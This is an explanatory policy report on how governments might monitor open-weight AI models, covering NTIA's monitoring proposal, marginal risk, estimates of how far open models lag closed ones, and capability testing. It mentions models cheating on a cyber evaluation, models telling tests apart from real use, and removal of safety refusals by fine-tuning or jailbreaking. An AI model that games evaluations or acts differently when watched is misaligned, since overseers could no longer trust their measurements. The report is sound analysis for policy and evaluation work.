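# Monitoring open-weight AI models: what governments should track before deciding policy on model release

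## Open-weight models and the case for monitoring before restricting

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen series and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The developers of closed models, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on servers they control and let outsiders use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Since 2023 governments have debated whether developers of very capable models should publish weights, because nobody can reverse the publication. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, proposed leaving releases unrestricted for now, tracking a list of risks continuously, and reconsidering when the evidence passes a threshold that the government has set in advance.

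### What a download contains and what it allows

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that it uses to calculate an output from an input such as a typed question. During training, the developer runs the model through a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. For a language model, the examples are trillions of fragments of text, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million in rented computing time, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the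 product of that spending and pays only for the hardware to run the model.

"Open-weight" implies less openness than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some set conditions on use. Llama has a restrictive licence and its training code is not released, so it is usually not considered open source.

A user who has a model's weights can run it on a personal computer, an organisation's own servers or rented cloud machines, without sending prompts or answers through the developer's systems. The user can also change the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, pruning removes parts of the model, and merging combines several models into one. All of these take far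 less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Users can then share the model, whether or not they have changed it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol whose design prevents any single party from controlling distribution.

The developer of a closed model can search its usage logs for abuse, ban accounts, withdraw the model, or replace it overnight with a corrected version. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual malicious users, but this does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A correction reaches only those who choose to install it, so a flaw in a popular model persists in every product whose maker does not update.

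Safeguards are hard to keep in place too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Most users would not know how to do this, but one competent team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

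The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Users also talk closed models out of their refusals, a practice called jailbreaking, and where a developer sells fine-tuning through its API, customers can use it to weaken the guardrails. The largest open models need data-centre hardware, so many of their users rely on commercial hosts. Hosts that specialise in serving models know which ones they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them. The loss of oversight is therefore probably greatest for models small enough to run at home.

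### The benefits of openness

The properties that reduce the developer's control also produce most of the benefits. A hospital or a bank can use a model on confidential records without sending them to an outside company. People without a reliable internet connection can still use a model. Small firms and researchers in poorer countries can adapt a model whose training they could never have paid for, and speakers of languages with little commercial value can get versions that the original developer had no reason to build. Kapoor and colleagues qualify the benefit to innovation, because developers of open models generally do not see how people use them and so lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve their products.

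Open weights allow research that API access does not. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, needs the weights. Replication needs a model that stays available, and developers of closed models regularly retire them. Some studies need a model without safety filters. One group cited by Kapoor and colleagues used language models to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. Outside auditors can also attack an open model with the same tools a real adversary would use. But some research needs more than the weights. To find out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, researchers have to see that data, which few developers publish.

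The developer of a closed model sets the bounds of acceptable behaviour for all its users, while open weights let others set different ones. Open models also lower the cost of entering the markets built on top of AI, though they do little about concentration among chip makers and the owners of computing power. The sources disagree about whether open models reduce the danger of monoculture, in which many applications fail together because they share one model. Kapoor and colleagues expect that they will, since users customise open models more heavily. Tse and colleagues warn that if a large share of applications are built on a handful of open models, the same flaws will spread through all of them. Which of these happens depends on how much users customise the models, which could be measured.

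Open-weight models also have security uses. Defenders can run a model on their own machines to look for weaknesses in their software, and can practise against the tools their attackers are likely to have. NTIA listed this as a public safety benefit but noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Focusing on it helps avoid blaming open models for harms that would have happened without them. For example, a language model that can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

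The estimated added risk of releasing an open model depends on the baseline used for comparison. Image generators that people use to make fake sexual pictures of real individuals are one example. An open generator adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues found that a user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and that once such a version circulates, people with no skill in image editing can use it. But if the baseline is the open generators already in circulation, some of which run on an iPhone or a MacBook, another of similar quality adds almost no risk. The harm to the victims is the same in both comparisons. A government that used Photoshop as its baseline would conclude that release policy bears much of the responsibility for this harm, while one that used existing generators would target the distribution of the specialised versions and of the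 pictures, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

To make such choices visible, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any study of misuse should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, give evidence of what open models add, consider how easily new defences could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven published studies against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they could not by themselves show an increased risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They stated their assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs regular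 checking, which is a reason to repeat measurements rather than rely on a single study.

NTIA adopted a stricter form of the concept. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater from large open models than from large closed models, smaller AI models and other technologies, and greater from future open models than from those already released. In its *Policy Approaches* chapter, the agency observed that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with open models much smaller than those it had been asked to study. Under a literal reading of the test, a large open model would therefore add no marginal risk here, although the harm is real and current. NTIA did warn against treating the test as permission to release a model, because the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

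A baseline of "what is already out there" also moves, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one. A monitoring programme would therefore also have to compare new releases with at least one fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year.

### How monitoring became the recommendation

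On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. In section 4.6, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back on models with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). He cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", and asked for views on voluntary, regulatory and international ways of handling them.

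The assignment covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The work went to NTIA, which asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report in July.

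One of the three options NTIA weighed was to restrict the availability of weights through bans, export controls, licences or mandatory staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps while checking for problems. Supporters argued that restriction would make biological weapons harder to build and keep rival states from basing their own systems on free models. NTIA countered that American restrictions would reduce transparency and safety research, would probably drive talent and investment to more permissive countries, and would do little if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code.

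At the other end, the government could accept openness and leave industry and researchers to detect the risks, or it could promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules. These options would burden developers least, but they would leave the government poorly placed to understand the risks as they developed, and active promotion might make some of them worse.

NTIA chose the middle option, continuous monitoring combined with the capacity to respond, mainly because it found the evidence too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA also reasoned that a prohibition would cut off much of the research that could produce better evidence. But monitoring would require specialist staff across many agencies, impose reporting duties that weigh most on small companies, and expose trade secrets. It could also use a good deal of public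 money without reducing the risks much.

NTIA admitted that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its recommendation was therefore largely to build that capacity, and the case for leaving releases unrestricted in the meantime relied on an institution that did not yet exist.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

NTIA described a programme that runs as a repeating cycle. The government would collect evidence by standardising audits of models, compelling audits where it had the authority, doing its own research and funding research by others. It would also keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, it would set one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. NTIA included a worked template in an appendix.

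Evaluating the evidence means comparing the indicators with their thresholds and open models with closed ones. NTIA wanted lawyers and social scientists involved at this stage, as well as engineers. It also cautioned against relying on any single number. The order had used a model's parameter count as a sign of its power, yet within months Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was outperforming the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. Only the older model met the size requirement in the order's definition.

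The government acts when an indicator reaches its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. It could restrict access to weights, but NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measure would come further downstream, in controls on physical materials, better filters against fraudulent email, moderation of content on platforms, or help for victims. NTIA also asked for indicators of benefit where the decision involves a trade-off, since a programme that measures only harms can't show whether they outweigh the benefits.

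Leading indicators change before a capability or harm appears in open-weight models, and lagging indicators change afterwards. A closed model's score on a difficult laboratory-planning test is a leading indicator if open models tend to reach the same score later. Police reports of AI-assisted fraud are a lagging indicator. Lagging indicators usually give firmer evidence of harm because they record events that have happened, but they come too late to prevent harm from a release that cannot be recalled. NTIA put most weight on leading indicators for that reason.

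Indicators also differ in what they measure. Technical indicators describe the model, including whether it handles images as well as text, how well it can act on outside systems, and how often it makes things up. Societal indicators describe the world around it, and NTIA's examples are how widely a system is adopted and the availability of physical materials that someone could combine with AI to create a threat. A societal indicator can be a leading indicator. For example, if a hazardous precursor becomes easier to buy, a previously harmless model may become more dangerous even though its weights haven't changed.

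### Evidence that comes after the release

Waiting for evidence is risky because releasing a model's weights is irreversible. If the first convincing sign of harm comes from a model that thousands of people have already copied, the government can no longer prevent its release. NTIA raised this objection to its own proposal, noting that most research examines models that are already out and so reveals little about the next one. It said that without changes in research and monitoring, evidence for restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

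Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. With open weights, waiting too long is harder to reverse than restricting too early, because a government cannot recall a released model. It can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, although the research and investment lost in the meantime may not come back.

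In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA argued that closed models give early evidence of what open models will do. It expected open models to show similar behaviour and performance "within months or years" of the leading closed ones. A government that tests closed models would then learn of a dangerous capability while it could still decide about open release. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". Its length has to be measured, and commenters disagreed about whether anyone could estimate it in general. The research group EleutherAI, for one, observed that the capabilities of open models depend on funding that a few rich backers could withdraw at will.

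The answer is a good one, but it holds only under three conditions. Testers need access to the closed models, which is why NTIA wanted audits of those that outperform the best open ones. The tests also have to work, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Finally, a comparable closed model has to come first. There is no such warning when a research group openly publishes a specialised model, such as one for designing proteins, from the start.

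Even where all this holds, testing a closed model predicts what an open one will be able to do, but not how people will use it. The abuse that closed developers find in their own logs helps a little here, and Tse and colleagues propose using it as a proxy for unobserved abuse of comparable open models. However, those logs only cover people who chose to use a monitored service. NTIA's answer therefore addresses the objection much better for capabilities than for harms.

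### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In another order, published at the end of the month (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to write an AI action plan.

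NTIA's report was non-binding advice, so the revocation did not repeal it. But the programme lost a source of evidence. NTIA had pointed to section 4.2(a) of the old order, which provided for developers of certain large models to give the government information including their safety test results. NTIA had also expected the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test leading models before and after launch. The institute continued, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) during 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*.

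The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 and archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It repeats several reasons NTIA had given a year earlier, including flexibility for startups, protection of sensitive data and the needs of academic research. It adds the geopolitical reason that open models could become global standards, so America should have leading ones "founded on American values". Some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The plan still leaves the decision on whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". It also gives NTIA the new task of convening stakeholders and helping small and medium-sized businesses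 adopt open models.

Among the options NTIA set out, this is a move from monitoring towards promotion. But the administration kept much of the measurement work. It asked NIST and CAISI to publish guidance that federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations, called for investment in testbeds and the science of measuring AI, and wanted researchers and agencies to meet at least twice a year to compare methods. It also wanted CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also lists evaluating national security risks in frontier models as a separate goal.

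The plan covers open weights and the evaluations ecosystem in separate sections. The administration did not set a threshold or name a finding in either section that would lead it to reconsider open release. Such triggers had been central to NTIA's design. The administration moved further on testing in June 2026, when President Trump asked companies to voluntarily share frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, Scientific American reported.

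## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

The lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If testers find in April that a closed model can write working attacks on web browsers, and open models usually match closed ones at such tasks six months later, the government can expect anyone to be able to download a model with that ability around October. The lag is the central leading indicator for release policy because few other indicators help governments predict when open models will gain a capability they lack.

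Estimates published in 2026 of how far open models trail closed ones range from two to eight months. They differ partly because open models trail further at some tasks than at others, and partly because the lag was calculated in different ways. A government that quotes an estimate without knowing how it was calculated could badly misjudge how much warning it has before open models match the capabilities of closed ones.

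### From test scores to months

To calculate a lag, researchers give every model a capability score, find the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, and subtract that date from the open model's release date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simple version of this method, with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

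The lag in months between open and closed models depends on both the gap in capability and how fast closed models improve. Suppose the best open model is 5 points behind the closed frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, the lag is 5/15 of a year, or 4 months. If the frontier slows to 7.5 points a year and the gap stays at 5 points, the lag doubles to 8 months, though the difference in ability is the same. A longer lag can therefore mean that closed developers have slowed down, so a monitoring programme should record the gap in both points and months.

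A new leading closed model arrives only every few months, so the measured lag also depends on which release it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months counting from the release of GPT-5, which it has matched, but five months counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it has not. Both conventions are in use. The government institutes tend to count from the release of the closed model with the most similar results, while yaroslavvb counts from the first closed model that scores at least as high as the open one.

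### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

Averaging test scores works poorly over several years. Models take different tests, and old tests become so easy that every new model gets nearly full marks. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, instead uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

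p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, it has an even chance of success. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. The abilities and difficulties are unknown beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. We can then compare two models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took both tests.

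Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI scales ability scores so that a 200-point increase triples the odds and a 400-point increase raises them about tenfold.

In May 2026 CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

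### Estimates from the two government institutes

Those scores come from an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, in which CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To compare models over time, it estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. The 95% confidence interval on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was plus or minus 28 points, but CAISI gave no interval for the eight-month estimate.

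In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, the next leading open model, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 on overall capability and with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The gaps between release dates are about six months overall and a little over four months on cyber. This does not establish that the overall gap narrowed from eight months to six, because the July tests left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

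The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open and closed models, appeared in July 2026 and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

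The range reflects two kinds of test. For the first, AISI used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The easiest level suited technically trained novices, and the hardest usually takes more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier.

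For the second, AISI had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 successive steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a frontier model in cyber tasks.

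AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than separate tasks. A model may also stall because it can't follow a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. But a real intrusion takes many steps, so a programme that tracked only short tasks could underestimate how far open models trail in the attacks that matter most. The best support for the shorter figure is that CAISI and AISI, using different tests, both found GLM-5.2's performance on cyber tasks comparable to that of Opus 4.6.

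### Estimates from outside government

The lowest well-documented estimate of the lag in general capability is four months, from Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, they repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

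This rule gives the open model the benefit of the doubt. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months. The gap in points, which does not depend on the rule, averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points would be a little over six months, close to the stricter result. The stricter rule is better for finding out which model is probably better, but the lenient rule suits a government that mainly fears missing the moment when open models catch up.

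A lag calculated on the day a leading open model is released is the smallest it will be until another strong open model appears, since the leader gets older in the meantime. Averaging the lag over days shows how far behind the best downloadable model is on a typical day.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, since January 2023. The rise to four months in the May estimate is small, and the point gaps are hard to compare. In October, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the table published with the May estimate, those two models are less than 3 points apart. Scores for old models can shift when Epoch recalculates the index, so a government following the trend should recompute past gaps with each edition.

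More specialised comparisons give longer lags. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* had earlier estimated a cyber lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used external data to put the general gap at four to eight months.

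The most optimistic estimate for open models comes from the hosting platform Hugging Face. Its autumn 2026 report put them two to five months behind closed ones at a tenth of the cost, according to the *Open source* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI. The news item compares GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens with Claude Fable 5 at $50, but gives neither the tests nor the rule for judging when a model has caught up. Without those details, and given Hugging Face's commercial interest in open models, its range deserves less weight than the estimates with a published method.

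| Estimate | Published | Comparison | Lag | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier, nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months | ±28 points on the model's score, none in months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US frontier, nine benchmarks in four domains | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) | Intervals on scores and trend lines |
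| AISI | July 2026 | Two open models and the closed frontier, cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | The range covers both kinds of test |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open and closed models each day, ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Gap of 7 to 11 points (90%) |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months | The range itself |
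| Hugging Face, via AIAIAI.FYI | Autumn 2026 | Open and proprietary models | 2 to 5 months | The range itself |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's general figures compare Chinese models with American ones, whereas AISI and Epoch compare open models with closed ones, which is the comparison governments need for release policy. The difference has mattered little during 2026 because the leading open models have been Chinese and the leading closed ones American, but that could change. If an American company published the weights of a model close to the frontier, the lag between open and closed models would shrink while the lag between China and the United States stayed the same. If the best Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag between open and closed models could grow even if China fell no further behind.

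The measured lag also depends on which open models are counted. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. These models are the hardest to oversee, so a monitoring programme should track their longer lag separately.

The choice of tasks can change the measured lag more than any of this. CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% and also trailed Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The model therefore had no visible lag in mathematics but was more than five months behind in hacking. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from an average of the two.

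A simpler problem is that some tests are too easy to show much of a gap between leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 all scored between 92% and 100% on the three mathematics tests that CAISI used in May. Adding more tests like these makes open models look closer to the frontier.

Public tests also tend to make the lag look shorter, because their questions and solutions can end up in training data and developers can tune models to do well on them. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's broader set, which included tests that DeepSeek could not have practised on, the lag was eight months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark whose tasks are public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%.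 The wider gap on PortBench may come partly from the tasks themselves, since SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing existing programs and PortBench involves rewriting programs in another language.

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules of a test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, found that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in an evaluation of its cyber capabilities. If testers count such runs as successes, the model looks closer to the frontier than it is. Closed models can break the rules too, so the effect on the measured lag depends on whether open or closed models do it more.

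Another difference is how much computing testers allow each model to use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex this was 3.1 hours, but it rose to 10.5 hours when the model's failed tasks were run again with a budget of 10 million tokens. The study also found that the task length for frontier models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than any of the lags in the table. Giving all models the same budget avoids the crudest distortion, but the size of that budget could still favour either open or closed models.

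Even with equal token budgets, models can differ greatly in cost. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times. The extra runs won't help with steps the DeepSeek model can never complete, but on steps it completes occasionally, they reduce the practical value of the closed model's lead. A lag calculated at equal cost would probably be shorter, and it would reflect the choice many attackers face.

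The test setup is a smaller source of doubt. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' published results on its own servers to check that it was running the models properly.

Finally, closed developers do not always release their best models. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate is probably too low whenever a company is holding back a stronger model. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users. A lag measured from public release would miss the months when such a model existed but few people could use it. For a government, the most useful starting date is the day its own testers first see the capability. Testers with access before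 release have more warning than the published lag suggests, but without that access they may not learn of a capability until it is months old.

### Objections to CAISI's eight months

One objection to CAISI's May estimate is that a few tests produced most of the gap. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and weights benchmarks equally within each domain. As a result, three of the nine benchmarks DeepSeek V4 Pro took (the cyber exercises, the abstract reasoning test and PortBench) carry half the total weight. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and was at most 7 points behind on the other six. An equally defensible weighting could have produced a noticeably shorter lag.

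A single ability score also fits some test results better than others. A 460-point difference should show up on any test that is not too easy or too hard for both models. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-5.5 scored 79%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 74% and Opus 4.6 72%. Gaps normally narrow somewhat when a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 despite its lower overall score, which suggests that the models have different strengths that one number cannot capture.

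The stated confidence interval does not cover either problem. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 the following April, the frontier gained more than 50 points a month, so an error of 28 points changes the estimated gap by only about two weeks. The choice of tests can easily change it by more than that. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the exercises. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which matters more because CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American models to lead.

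CAISI has partly answered this by committing to the benchmark suite in advance, so it did not choose the tests because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them. Private tests are also the best available protection against memorisation, which can make public scores unreliable. Both of the private or semi-private benchmarks are among the three with the largest gaps, so removing those three to balance the average would also remove the results least likely to reflect memorisation.

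The GLM-5.2 report then supplied much of the missing method. It defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than any earlier model from the same country. CAISI draws straight trend lines through these models, starting with OpenAI's o1, and shows the range of lines that fit the data. It also calculates a separate cyber score alongside the general one. These additions make the figures easier to check, though the weighting remains a matter of judgement. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far one Chinese model trailed on a demanding set of tests, but a weaker forecast of when open models will match a particular dangerous capability. A government would do better to use the lag for that capability.

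### Danger and sudden jumps

The lag between open and closed models measures their relative capability, not how much harm they can do. Open models could catch up without creating any danger if no model could help an attacker. But if the best closed models passed a dangerous level of capability a year ago, an open model six months behind has passed it too.

GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index. Yet in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to build attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing and could let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer. A closed model could have done the same half a year earlier, but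 that delay makes users safer only if somebody used it to strengthen the defences.

An average lag also gives little warning of a sudden jump in open models' abilities. In July 2026, AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large advances in hacking that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the code that runs web programs in Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on any.

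In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that the ability to build such attacks had spread within months of Mythos Preview's announcement. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Their result is still compatible with Epoch's longer lag, since a model can trail on average but come close to the frontier on one task. CAISI had also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, so the best open models were already improving in this area.

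Lags of this kind measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, while the policy question is when open models will match today's closed ones. These lags leave out closed models that no open model has matched yet. A closed model that is a large advance may keep its lead much longer than the past average, and an open developer that finds a cheaper training method may catch up much sooner.

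The calculation also fails if an open model takes the lead. Under yaroslavvb's formula, there would be no earlier closed model to count from, and Epoch's daily measure would stop at zero. The gap in points would turn negative and show the size of the lead, but only after the open model's release.

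## Testing open models for dangerous capabilities

A government can use the lag to predict roughly when open models will gain an ability, but someone has to test a new model to learn what it can do. A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model performs tasks that would help a person cause serious harm, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. Testers of a closed model mainly need to know what the developer's service will do for a user, while testers of an open-weight model need to know what a capable attacker could do after changing the weights, and how much of that the attacker could already do without the model.

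Testers choose a risk, set baselines, test the model as released, estimate its worst-case capability, and report what the model adds beyond the baselines. Worst-case capability is what a skilled and well-funded user could get the model to do after modifying it. Published government tests rarely include that estimate, although it matters most for a release that nobody can undo.

### Choosing the risk and the baselines

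Testers start from a harm and look for the abilities that attackers lack. Tse and colleagues call these "bottleneck capabilities" because they most directly determine whether the harm can happen. In biology, the bottleneck may be the skill to make a delicate laboratory procedure work. In hacking, it is often the exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to take control of it.

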